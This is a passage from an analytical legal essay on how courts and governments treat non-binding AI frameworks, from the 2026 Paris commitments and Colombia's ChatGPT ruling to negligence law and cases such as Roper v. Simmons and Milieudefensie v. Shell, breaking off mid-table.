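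ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut the models down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm. Signatories also agree to improve early warnings of serious incidents and publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository.

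Much of this repeats older promises, such as the White House commitments of 2023, which covered outside testing and public reporting on capabilities and limitations. The companies' record on those commitments was mixed. The repository is more promising because, if developers published results there in a standard format, researchers could compare them without searching through hundreds of company documents, as Wang and colleagues had to.

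Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement contains no timetable and no sanctions. The Seoul commitments were voluntary too, but they had a deadline, so METR could count who met it.

NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Macron said he had obtained commitments "from everyone". According to Libnanews, the French presidency announced that all seven participating companies had signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended. Participating governments disagreed about how much their approaches should have in common, and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

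The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies have published safety frameworks. Google did not sign, yet it has published four versions of its framework since 2024. Mistral signed in Paris and had also signed in Seoul two and a half years earlier, but in late 2025 METR still listed it among the companies that had promised a framework and not published one.

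## Court rulings on AI and the frameworks they cite

Judges have to explain their decisions, so it is easier to see what a cited framework contributed in a ruling than in a policy paper. One test is whether the remaining reasons would still support the outcome if the citation were deleted. This test misses any framework that influenced a judge who never mentioned it, but it identifies citations that the written reasoning didn't need.

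### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In January 2023 a Colombian judge upheld a lower court's ruling for a mother living in extreme poverty, who wanted her autistic son's health insurer to waive its fees and pay for transport to his therapy. The judge then asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether an autistic child is exempt from such fees, and copied the questions and answers into his judgment.

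While reviewing a case, Colombia's Constitutional Court decided on its own initiative to examine a possible violation of the right to due process. In the ruling, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, three justices surveyed eleven soft-law texts, including the OECD Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation, the G7 code and a 2018 charter on AI in courts from a Council of Europe commission. The justices wrote that such texts are not binding but are worth consulting when drafting rules.

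The justices then surveyed rules in the EU and the United States because of the "marked influence" they can have on other countries, especially poorer ones. The justices did not defer to these rules, however, and warned that imported rules can prove irrelevant, ineffective or even counterproductive.

The main question was whether the judge or ChatGPT had made the decision. Colombian law entitles people to a judge appointed by law, and the justices held that this judge must be human. If a judge lets AI interpret the facts, weigh the evidence or reach the decision, the judgment is invalid. This judgment was valid because the judge had stated his position and applied the relevant law and a similar 2016 precedent before he consulted ChatGPT. The justices still criticised him for explaining too little about the tool and for including inaccurate information from ChatGPT, which had named the wrong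 statute as the source of the exemption.

| Source | How the justices used it | Effect on the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to a lawfully appointed judge | As the test of whether the judgment was valid | Decisive |
| The appeal judge's written judgment and testimony | To establish that he had decided before consulting ChatGPT | Decisive |
| Their own trial of ChatGPT | Three officials asked it the judge's questions and got answers that varied with the context they gave | Supported the criticism that he had disclosed too little |
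| A recital of the EU AI Act | To support leaving final decisions to people | None visible, because they had already derived this from Colombian law |
| OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts | As background | None on whether the judgment was valid |

The justices also ranked legal sources. A judgment must cite the constitution and statutes to be valid, and leaving out legislative history or respected scholarship may weaken it. Comparative law is optional, so a judgment can be valid without citing what other countries do. The justices did not place soft law in this ranking.

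### Sources the justices read second-hand

The justices took some of the international material from other people's summaries. Their list of NIST's four principles for explainable AI came from an outside submission whose author recommended reading the original. Under the first principle, a system should provide evidence or reasons for its results. The justices restated this as a much weaker requirement to tell people whether AI was used. They mentioned NIST's AI RMF separately, in a list of American initiatives.

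Their ruling, which instructs judges to verify ChatGPT's output, also repeats a claim that about 62% of the information on the internet is unreliable, unverified or possibly false. It attributes the claim to Ireland's statistics office, but the wording matches a submission from an organisation called Mujeres TIC, and the footnote links only to the office's home page. Such a figure would also be very hard to measure.

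Later in the ruling, the justices repeat the OECD's five principles in the OECD's order but attribute them to "the above instruments", meaning a regional charter and a Council of Europe document. A reader could mistake this repetition for new support for the OECD's ideas. Greenberg found similar distortions in the medical papers on beta amyloid.

None of these slips affected the boy's case, but they suggest that a citation from a country's highest constitutional court is weak evidence that its judges assessed the framework.

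### From twelve principles to binding guidelines

Besides settling the dispute, the justices announced twelve principles for judges and court staff who use AI, including transparency, privacy, verification, human control and "non-substitution of human rationality". Paragraph 423, which defines the principles, cites no sources.

By a rough count, eight of the twelve principles have a counterpart in UNESCO's Recommendation. This is only modest evidence of influence, because Colombian law already protected privacy and equality and required judges to give their own reasons. The clearest borrowing is in the last principle, suitability, which closely follows a 2022 Colombian law that allows technology in court proceedings to "facilitate and speed up access to justice". Without the soft-law survey, the list might have been somewhat different, but the boy would still have won.

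The principles have legal authority because Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered judges and staff to apply them. The court also extended the ruling beyond the parties and gave the council that administers the country's courts four months from notification to issue guidance. UNESCO's Recommendation had contained the same ideas since 2021, but it did not bind any Colombian judge.

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura adopted its guidelines on 16 December 2024 in *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024). They are mandatory for judges and court staff but are not a statute, according to AI Justice Atlas' *Colombia* (2026).

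International texts had a more visible effect here than in the ruling. The council took its definitions mainly from UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe commission that wrote the 2018 charter. Its definition of an AI system is a Spanish translation of the OECD's 2023 wording. If a judge and the council disagreed about whether court software counted as AI, they would therefore be interpreting the OECD's definition.

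The guidelines contain fifteen principles. Eleven restate the ruling's twelve, two of which the council merged. The other four cover fundamental rights, collaborative governance, information security and explainability. All four have counterparts in UNESCO's Recommendation, and in the preamble the council credits UNESCO with continuing advice under an alliance formed in October 2024, so UNESCO probably influenced at least some of the four.

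The addition on explainability says only that judges and staff "may" use tools that give reasons for their results. Other parts of the guidelines are stricter. Judges and staff must avoid the free versions of general chatbots, and when AI contributes to a substantive decision, they must record the tool, its provider, the date and the prompts. The preamble doesn't attribute these duties to any particular source.

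Colombia would probably have had guidelines even without the ruling. In July 2024, before the ruling, the council surveyed judges and court staff. About 30% of respondents had used AI at work, and 92% wanted guidelines. The council's president later said the ruling supported an approach the council was already building (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). The ruling added a deadline and a list of minimum contents for the guidelines.

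### Whether Colombia and UNESCO count as two endorsements

AI Justice Atlas describes Colombia as the first country to implement UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courts. This is misleading because UNESCO was still consulting on a draft when the justices ruled, and Fortune (2024) reported its call for such guidelines six days later. According to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025), UNESCO released the final version in December 2025. Colombia had adopted its own guidelines a year earlier. The September 2025 edition of AI Justice Atlas correctly called the UNESCO text a draft, but the March 2026 edition dropped that word.

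Some people also contributed to the work of both UNESCO and Colombia's judiciary. The credits in UNESCO's draft guidelines (2024) include Felipe Guzmán, a consultant to Colombia's judicial council, and Agneris Sampieri, a Mexican lawyer whose submission the Constitutional Court quoted. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor in Bogotá, was the final guidelines' lead author, according to Mincom, the website of Cuba's communications ministry. The Universidad de los Andes' *Relatoría/Memorias de la Tercera Mesa Multi-Actor sobre Regulación de IA en Colombia* (2024) records that he had also been on the programme of a Colombian workshop on regulating AI, in a session that the judicial council's president moderated.

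There is nothing improper about this, since UNESCO would want advice from people who know how courts work. But UNESCO's and Colombia's endorsements of the same principles are not independent, because some of the same experts were involved in both.

### Facial recognition in Moscow and Cardiff

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man who had carried a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist on the Moscow metro. Police found images of his protest on Telegram. They apparently used facial recognition to identify him and then find him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

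The European Court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to free expression and private life. The judgment includes the Council of Europe's non-binding 2021 guidelines on facial recognition among its international materials, but the outcome didn't depend on them. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with these rights only if doing so has a proper legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. The man had protested peacefully, committed at most a minor offence and endangered nobody. The Court could apply its own earlier case law on how police collect and keep personal data.

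The guidelines may have influenced the Court's description of facial recognition as highly intrusive and its statement that live use needed an especially strong justification. If future judges rely on that passage, they will be following the Court's precedent and won't need the guidelines.

A British case gave non-binding documents a larger role. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a watchlist. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales had to decide whether the law limited this power clearly enough. It looked at legislation, a government code on surveillance cameras that police had to take into account, and the force's own policies. It found that these left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

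The police might have won this part of the case if the code and policies had set clear limits on both points. Those documents mattered because they governed this police force's conduct. A UNESCO framework with equally clear limits would not have filled the gap, however many governments had endorsed it, unless the police or the government had adopted those limits.

### Guidance for lawyers who use AI

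Courts have also cited AI guidance when lawyers submitted invented cases. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London considered two lawsuits in which lawyers had cited nonexistent cases. The judges listed guidance from professional bodies that had warned of this risk. They referred lawyers to their regulators because lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court.

That duty is much older than generative AI, so the referrals would have been justified without the guidance. The guidance made it harder for lawyers to say that nobody could have known about the problem. Yet the judges said that guidance alone was not enough to stop the misuse of AI, which suggests that its practical authority over the profession had been limited.

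### Voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care

Non-binding frameworks have a more regular role in negligence law. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her injury. Voluntary standards are mostly relevant to how much care was reasonable.

In a South Carolina case, a girl broke her leg on a school's monkey bars. Her family wanted the jury to see playground safety guidelines from a federal agency and a private standards body. The trial judge excluded them, and the jury found for the school district. In *Elledge* (2000), the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because the guidelines could be relevant without binding the district. The state's Supreme Court later upheld that decision.

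So a non-binding text can affect the outcome of a lawsuit as evidence, much like an expert's testimony. The jury at a new trial could read the playground guidelines and still decide that the school had been careful enough.

Common practice is not conclusive either. In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led prudent captains to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices.

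The ruling limits how much authority an AI framework can gain from wide adoption. A developer that follows the framework everyone uses could still be negligent if that framework omits an obvious and affordable precaution. A safeguard that only two developers use could also become the standard of care if a court thinks the others should have used it. Medical malpractice is the main exception, because many American courts have let doctors' customary practice set the standard.

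Being widely known can still help a framework in court, because a litigant can more easily argue that a reasonable company would have heard of it and of the risks it describes. Wide recognition can also help get the text admitted as evidence. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert who relies on a treatise or pamphlet may have passages read to the jury if the publication is shown to be a "reliable authority". Frequent citation by regulators would support that argument, though a respected expert's testimony could be enough.

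Government citations can't show that companies follow the framework. If forty governments cite the AI RMF but few hospitals use it, a plaintiff suing a hospital would have trouble showing that following it is customary.

### A lawsuit over a medical chatbot

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home, and she has a heart attack. She sues for negligence and points out that the AI RMF recommends testing a system in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. The clinic had tested its chatbot only on textbook cases.

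A judge would probably let the jury consider this. The clinic could reply that the AI RMF is voluntary and doesn't specify how many tests to run or what error rate is acceptable. The patient would also have to prove that better testing would have revealed the fault in time. A playground guideline that gives a safe height for equipment is easier to use in court because a jury can compare that height with the equipment's actual height.

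The AI RMF could also help the clinic. If the clinic had tested the chatbot on messages from real patients, recorded the results and fixed the problems it found, its records would be good evidence of care, though they would not guarantee that it won. A separate statutory defence, like the one in Texas, would depend on the statute's conditions.

### Whether courts already use the AI RMF this way

Fryc writes in the summary of the Future of Privacy Forum's survey that courts "are already using" frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. The claim in the body of the survey is only that courts "can" use them.

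The cases Fryc cites support only the weaker claim. For the general rule on voluntary standards, Fryc relies on *Elledge* and on a 2012 ruling in a lawsuit against the cruise line Royal Caribbean. Both rulings predate the AI RMF, so neither court could have used it. The one AI case in the survey is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. Fryc cites it to show that plaintiffs are bringing product liability claims, and doesn't suggest that the judge applied the AI RMF.

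Such claims may not depend on reasonable care, because under strict liability a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. According to Fryc, most American courts will consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective, but courts in a minority of states will not. In those states, a jury deciding whether a chatbot was defective might never see proof that its developer followed ISO/IEC 42001.

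Fryc also describes how following industry standards can help a defendant avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. However, courts have allowed such damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but resisted safer designs to save money or failed to warn people of a remaining danger they knew about. A developer that ignored a serious danger revealed by its own tests could therefore still face punitive damages, even if it had followed the AI RMF.

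Fryc's prediction that the AI RMF will influence negligence cases is reasonable, because American courts have used voluntary standards in such cases for decades. But the survey doesn't identify a case in which the AI RMF has had this influence. Where courts are concerned, its claim that voluntary frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements" therefore rests on a prediction. If companies repeat the summary's wording to one another, they may adopt the AI RMF in the mistaken belief that courts have already relied on it, which would give the framework practical authority.

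### Lawsuits that quote a company's own policies

A plaintiff can also quote the defendant's own rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its published instructions on how its models should handle conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

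The older versions of a policy may be the most useful to plaintiffs. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements the defendant made after an injury, because allowing it would discourage improvements. That rule doesn't protect a stricter policy that the company abandoned before the injury, so plaintiffs can use it to show that the company knew of the risk and had a workable way to reduce it. The parents would still have to prove that the change made the product unreasonably dangerous and contributed to their son's death.

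A company that breaks its own rules is not automatically negligent. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store in Indiana and won damages. The trial judge had told the jury that Wal-Mart's safety manual was evidence of what the company considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. The jury could consider the manual, but not as Wal-Mart's admission of what the law required.

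The ruling makes sense as policy, because turning a company's strictest internal rule into its legal duty would encourage the company to write weaker rules. California's SB 53 already gives large AI developers a similar incentive.

Shareholders who sue over broken promises can also lose because the promises were too general to be statements of fact. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it. The court considered the code aspirational, not a factual statement about what everyone at the company was doing. A claim based on a developer's promise to "put safety first" would probably fail for the same reason. A statement that the developer had completed a particular test before release is specific enough that a court could find it false.

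Frontier safety frameworks would be unusually useful evidence of foreseeability, because developers describe the disasters they worry about in them. Suppose a developer kept training a model after it crossed a threshold at which the company's framework called for a halt, and criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could quote the framework to show that the developer had foreseen this kind of attack and identified a precaution.

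The hospital could still lose. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for crimes by strangers, and the developer could argue that the criminals would have succeeded with another model. If other developers had adopted the same halt rule, the hospital could present it as industry practice and not just one company's ambition. Judges would have much more reason to consider how many developers followed the rule than how many had cited it.

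## How courts use foreign judgments and non-binding instruments

Judges cited texts that did not bind them long before anyone wrote an AI framework. They have used other countries' judgments, codes of medical ethics and UN guidance for business. In some of these cases wide endorsement clearly helped a text, but in others endorsement by nearly every government made no difference.

### World opinion in *Roper v. Simmons*

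The best-known American dispute over foreign law arose in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). Missouri meant to execute Christopher Simmons for a murder he had committed there at 17. The Court held, five to four, that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before age 18.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave two domestic grounds. Thirty states did not allow the juvenile death penalty, including twelve that had no death penalty at all. The majority also judged adolescents less blameworthy than adults because they are less mature, give in more easily to pressure and have less settled characters. Kennedy then noted that the United States was the only country that still officially allowed the juvenile death penalty. He wrote that world opinion did not control the outcome but provided "respected and significant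 confirmation". Calabresi (2005) quotes that sentence at the start of *The Supreme Court and foreign sources of law*, a study of two hundred years of the Court's practice.

The two domestic grounds would still support the ruling without the passage on foreign law. But Justice Scalia argued in his dissent that foreign approval has no place in a judicial opinion unless it is part of the basis for the judgment, and he believed it was part of the basis for this one.

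Justice O'Connor's dissent is better evidence of how much the foreign consensus weighed, because she was willing to consider it and still voted the other way. *Justice O'Connor the Internationalist* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2005) reproduces the passage in which she rejected Scalia's view that foreign and international law have no place in such cases. So six of the nine justices accepted that foreign law could be relevant. But O'Connor saw no genuine American consensus against the juvenile death penalty, and she did not think near-unanimity among the world's governments could make up for that.

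Foreign practice may have mattered more to Kennedy. In 1989 he joined an opinion that allowed states to execute people for crimes committed at 16 or 17 and dismissed other countries' practice as irrelevant. By 2005 he had changed his mind on both points. But five states had also abandoned such executions between those years, and *Justice Anthony Kennedy's Comparative Constitutionalism* traces his interest in comparative law to before his nomination. We can't tell from the 2005 opinion why he changed his mind.

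### The charge of selective citation

Scalia also accused the majority of citing foreign law when it agreed with their views and ignoring it otherwise, which he called "sophistry". Most countries do not automatically exclude illegally obtained evidence from trials, whereas American courts then largely did, and most restricted abortion more tightly than the Court's precedents allowed. The justices had not changed their precedents on either issue to match foreign law.

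The charge has more force against the Court's practice over many cases than against *Roper* itself. Kennedy did not pick a few sympathetic countries, since his claim covered all of them. What the justices selected was the question on which to look abroad. A reader of *Roper* therefore learns something true about juvenile executions, but would be wrong to conclude that foreign law generally guides the Court. (Scalia also doubted that every government obeyed its own ban, which is a fair objection to any count of official texts.)

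A judge who cites AI frameworks could cite them selectively, because there are dozens to choose from. Suppose twelve well-known frameworks address a disputed practice, and each has a one-in-five chance of containing a passage that supports it. If those chances are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one framework supports the practice. A lawyer who quotes only that framework therefore shows very little, and would show much more by reporting the positions of all twelve, even if only seven agreed.

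Scalia did think American judges should give respectful consideration to foreign rulings when interpreting a treaty their countries shared. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), a passenger with asthma had died after a flight attendant refused to move him further from the smokers. The justices had to decide whether this was an "accident" under a treaty on air travel. Scalia complained in dissent that the majority had disregarded English and Australian rulings on the same treaty term. He gave those two rulings more weight than he gave the laws of the rest of the world a year later in *Roper v. Simmons*, which did not involve interpreting a shared treaty.

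His reason applies in part to AI laws that copy a common source. A Texas judge who had to decide whether a program "infers" its outputs could learn from a European ruling on the same word, because both legislatures took it from the OECD. But Texas and the EU, unlike countries that join a treaty, have not agreed to apply one rule.

### South Africa's duty to consider international law

South African judges have less freedom to ignore international law. Under section 39 of the 1996 Constitution, a court interpreting the Bill of Rights "must consider international law" and "may consider foreign law". International law here means mainly treaties and custom, and foreign law means other countries' statutes and judgments.

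The Constitutional Court had already worked with a similar clause in the interim constitution. In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), which abolished South Africa's death penalty, the court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, discussed American and Indian judgments that had upheld capital punishment. He explained that he would not follow them because both countries' constitutions contemplate that the state may take a life through proper legal procedure, whereas the interim constitution protected the right to life without that qualification. Chaskalson dealt openly with the foreign law that went against him, which Scalia said his own colleagues failed to do.

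Section 39 of the South African Constitution lets judges leave out foreign judgments, even those that count against their conclusions, but requires them to consider international law. In *Makwanyane*, Chaskalson held that international law in this sense includes non-binding texts, which judges can use as tools of interpretation.

In *Glenister* (2011), the majority of a South African court drew on an OECD report that it acknowledged was not binding. Parliament had disbanded an elite anti-corruption unit and given its work to a new unit inside the police. The court held, by five votes to four, that the new unit was too exposed to political interference. The report helped because South Africa had already ratified treaties that require independent anti-corruption bodies, and the majority had to work out what independence involves.

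A South African court could use UNESCO's Recommendation on AI in much the same way. If the police introduced facial recognition in public places, the legal duty would come from the constitutional right to privacy, and the Recommendation's provision against mass surveillance could help the judges decide what that right protects. If they followed *Makwanyane* in treating non-binding texts as international law, they would have to consider the Recommendation, but they could still give it little weight. As with the EU recommendations in *Grimaldi*, the number of governments that had cited the text would not affect the duty to consider it.

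### How often supreme courts cite one another

Judges cite foreign courts less often than famous cases suggest. Gelter and Siems (2013), in *Language, legal origins, and culture before the Courts*, searched 636,172 decisions that ten European supreme courts issued between 2000 and 2007. The courts were those of Ireland, England and Wales, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Italy and Spain. They found 1,430 citations of one of these courts by another, or about one for every 445 decisions.

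Even that average is misleading, because Irish judges citing English courts and Austrian judges citing German ones account for more than half of the total. Ten courts can form 90 such one-way pairs, so the other 88 shared fewer than 715 citations over eight years, or about one a year per pair.

Using regression analysis, Gelter and Siems found that judges were more likely to cite courts in countries that had large populations and little corruption, or that shared their language, legal family or culture. Knowing the other court's language appeared to matter more than legal tradition, culture or politics. Judges therefore seem to have cited good reasoning from the decisions they could read, rather than searching all of Europe for the best reasoning on each point.

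Shared law provides a better justification for some of the concentration. Austria kept a commercial code of German origin after the Second World War, so a German ruling on a clause of that code was often a ruling on the Austrian clause too. English precedents had a similar place in Irish law, which grew out of the same common law. In both cases, courts cited foreign rulings because the countries already shared a text or doctrine.

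Later counts cover more courts. *A Network Analysis of Judicial Cross-Citations in Europe* (Siems, 2022) examines 2,967 citations between the supreme courts for private law in the 28 countries then in the EU, an average of about four for each of the 756 one-way pairs of courts. *Asymmetric cross-citations in private law* (D'Andrea, Divissenko et al., 2021) emphasises that the citations are also lopsided. Austrian courts cite German rulings heavily, and more than German courts cite Austrian ones. This pattern is poor evidence of mutual endorsement, since the courts that receive most of the citations have often not examined the courts that cite them.

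Citation rates elsewhere vary widely. Ng and Jacobson reported in 2017 that courts in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore cite foreign common-law cases in more than 60% of their reported opinions. David Zaring found in 2006 that US federal courts rarely cite foreign decisions and that the rate had hardly changed over time, so the dispute over *Roper* concerned an uncommon practice. These figures are not strictly comparable, because reported opinions are a selected group and the European study searched almost all decisions. But no plausible difference in the quality of foreign law could explain the gap. Singapore's inheritance of English law and its judges' use of English may help explain it.

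A citation count also includes citations that contributed nothing to the decision. In *Citations to Foreign Courts*, Gelter and Siems found that many of the references the ten European courts made to one another's rulings were superficial. They still defended the practice against critics who consider it illegitimate. Their results suggest that these critics worried too much, because a passing reference to a foreign court can hardly displace national law.

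Judges would probably cite the OECD Principles and NIST's AI RMF more often than a better framework in Korean, because both are free, short enough to read, written in English and backed by large, rich countries. The defence of foreign citation based on Condorcet's jury theorem requires judges to take an unbiased count of independent decisions, and judges who read mainly decisions from one or two neighbouring jurisdictions are not doing that.

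### How consent to medical experiments became a rule

Non-binding instruments have sometimes influenced courts more than foreign judgments have. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria, Pfizer gave an experimental antibiotic, Trovan, to about 100 sick children and an established drug to another 100. Families later alleged that nobody had told them the treatment was an experiment, that eleven of the children died, and that others were left blind, deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged. They sued in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over certain violations of international law.

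In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit voted two to one to revive a case that the trial judge had dismissed. According to Harvard Law School's *Second Circuit Rules on Customary International Law and ATS* (2009), the majority required the families to point to a norm that was universal and obligatory, definite in content, and of mutual concern to states.

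The majority relied on four main sources, and only one of them was a treaty:

- the Nuremberg Code, ten principles that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors
- the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a private body, first adopted in 1964
- research guidelines from another private body, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences
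- the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits medical experiments without free consent

The trial judge had taken such sources one at a time and found that none gave the families a right to sue. The majority considered them together. The majority wrote, in a passage that the law firm McGuireWoods quotes in a client note, that a court cannot stop its inquiry just because some of the sources are not binding.

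The majority based much of its argument for universality on states' domestic law and practice. It counted at least 84 countries whose laws required informed consent in medical research. According to Opinio Juris' *Does Involuntary Medical Testing by a Corporation Violate International Law?* (2009), it also used the practice of the United States, where regulators had long required consent.

Without the Declaration of Helsinki, the majority would still have had a treaty article and the laws of 84 countries. Its case for a universal legal norm would have been much weaker without the national laws, because it would have relied on the treaty article, a criminal verdict and two statements by private associations. The Declaration had its main effect earlier. The majority credited it with spurring governments to regulate experiments, and by 2009 those governments' laws could provide most of the support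 for the majority's argument.

Judge Wesley's dissent in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc.* treated the Declaration and the research guidelines as the aspirations of private bodies, and gave the Nuremberg Code little weight because it accompanied a criminal verdict. Wesley also argued that national laws are significant evidence of custom only if express international agreements support them. Theft, for example, does not violate international law even though every country punishes it. He added that even if international law bars states from experimenting on people without consent, the sources did not show that the same rule applied to private companies.

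Wesley was right that national laws alone do not establish custom, which requires states to act from a sense of legal obligation. But this norm, unlike the ban on theft, had a widely ratified treaty behind it. The majority also explained why the norm mattered to other countries. Distrust after the Trovan trial had contributed to a boycott of polio vaccination in the same region, and polio then spread across borders. Wesley's objection about private companies is harder to answer.

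No court decided whether Pfizer had broken the norm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2010, as Hetland records in a law-journal article, and the parties settled the following year. The Court has since sharply limited the statute's use for conduct abroad and barred such suits against foreign companies. Someone harmed by an AI system overseas would find it very hard to repeat even this partial success.

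### Declarations that were too vague to apply

Six years earlier, in *Flores v. Southern Peru Copper Corporation* (2003), other judges of the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, had refused to give non-binding texts this kind of weight. The plaintiffs lived near the company's copper operations in Peru and blamed its pollution for their asthma and lung disease. They sued under the same statute, claiming that the company had violated rights to life, health and sustainable development under customary international law.

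In *Flores v. Southern Peru Copper Corp*, the trial judge dismissed the claim because the residents had not shown that severe pollution inside one country violates universally recognised norms. On appeal, the residents relied on treaties, UN resolutions and declarations, including the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which more than 170 governments proclaimed that people are entitled to a healthy and productive life in harmony with nature.

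The appeals judges agreed with the trial judge. They found the rights to life and health too indefinite to be rules of customary law, and regarded declarations of this kind as statements of what some countries and organisations hoped for. Nothing in the Rio Declaration, for example, would help a judge decide whether a smelter could lawfully release one tonne of sulphur dioxide a day or a thousand.

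The Declaration of Helsinki carried more weight in these cases than the Rio Declaration, although it had fewer endorsements. It was written by a doctors' association, while governments themselves had adopted the Rio Declaration. But the judges in *Abdullahi* could apply the medical rule by asking whether the families had consented, a question they could answer, and could show that dozens of countries had laws on consent. The residents in Peru could point to no such specific test or widespread legislation for the level of pollution they suffered.

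### *Milieudefensie v. Shell*

The most ambitious use of non-binding guidance against a company comes from the Netherlands, where the law makes it unlawful to break unwritten rules of proper social conduct. The environmental group Milieudefensie, several other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals sued Shell, arguing that it was breaking those rules by failing to cut its carbon dioxide emissions fast enough.

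In *Verdict Climatecase Shell* (2021), the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, which made up about 85% of the total, but Shell only had to make a serious effort to reduce these. In a case note, Macchi and van Zeben call the judgment the first to impose a specific duty of this kind on a private company beyond what governments already required.

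Human rights treaties are mainly addressed to states, so the judges relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to hold Shell responsible too. The Principles state that companies should avoid harming human rights and should address harm they are involved in. The judges acknowledged that the Principles create no legal obligations but followed them as an "authoritative and internationally endorsed" text. They added that, because the content was universally endorsed, it made no difference whether Shell had committed itself to the Principles.

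Of the rulings discussed here, this one comes closest to holding that wide endorsement gives a text authority. The judges noted that the Guiding Principles agreed with the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but the OECD had added its human rights chapter in 2011 to match the Guiding Principles, so that part of the endorsement was not independent.

Shell appealed, and in *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024) the Hague Court of Appeal rejected all the claims, but its reasoning still drew on the guidance. The judges discussed the Guiding Principles, the OECD guidelines and other texts, including an ISO guide to net-zero targets and principles written by legal experts. They concluded that companies like Shell have an obligation to limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it, and that this obligation followed partly from texts to which Shell had subscribed.

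In 2021 the district judges said that Shell's own commitment to the texts was irrelevant, but the appeal judges mentioned it repeatedly. They did not say whether a company that had never endorsed the texts would escape the obligation. If commitment does matter, a defendant's own endorsement may carry more weight in court than dozens of endorsements by governments.

The campaigners failed to persuade the appeal judges to set a percentage by which Shell must cut its emissions. Climate scientists broadly agree that the world must cut emissions by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but this is an average over all countries and industries. The judges said the average might not suit Shell, which sells oil and gas but no coal. For example, if a power station replaces coal that caused 100 units of emissions with gas from Shell that causes 50, Shell's emissions rise by 50 while the world's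 fall by 50. A fixed limit on Shell could discourage the switch.

The judges then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. Even in Milieudefensie's own recalculation, the experts' estimates of the necessary cut ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, was a more neutral source. In 2021 it projected cuts of 35% in oil and 18% in gas by 2030, but in 2023 it changed these to 28% and 23%. The judges refused to turn the agency's forecast into a binding standard for one company because the forecast kept changing and was never meant to be such a standard.

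The court saw no threatened violation in the emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys, because Shell had already cut these by 31% from their 2016 level and planned to bring the cut to 50% by 2030.

The guidance therefore helped to establish a duty, but the court made no order to enforce it. Without the guidance, the link from human rights to corporate responsibility would have been much weaker. The judges also said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with the duty, though they did not have to decide this. A claimant in another case could use that remark as a starting point.

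The dispute is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Shell (2026) says the justices will review whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Milieudefensie (2026) maintains that a specific percentage has a solid legal basis. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected an advisory opinion from the court's advocate general in late 2026 or early 2027, and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

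### How AI frameworks compare

| Text | Who made it | A question judges could answer with it | Have states enacted it? | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
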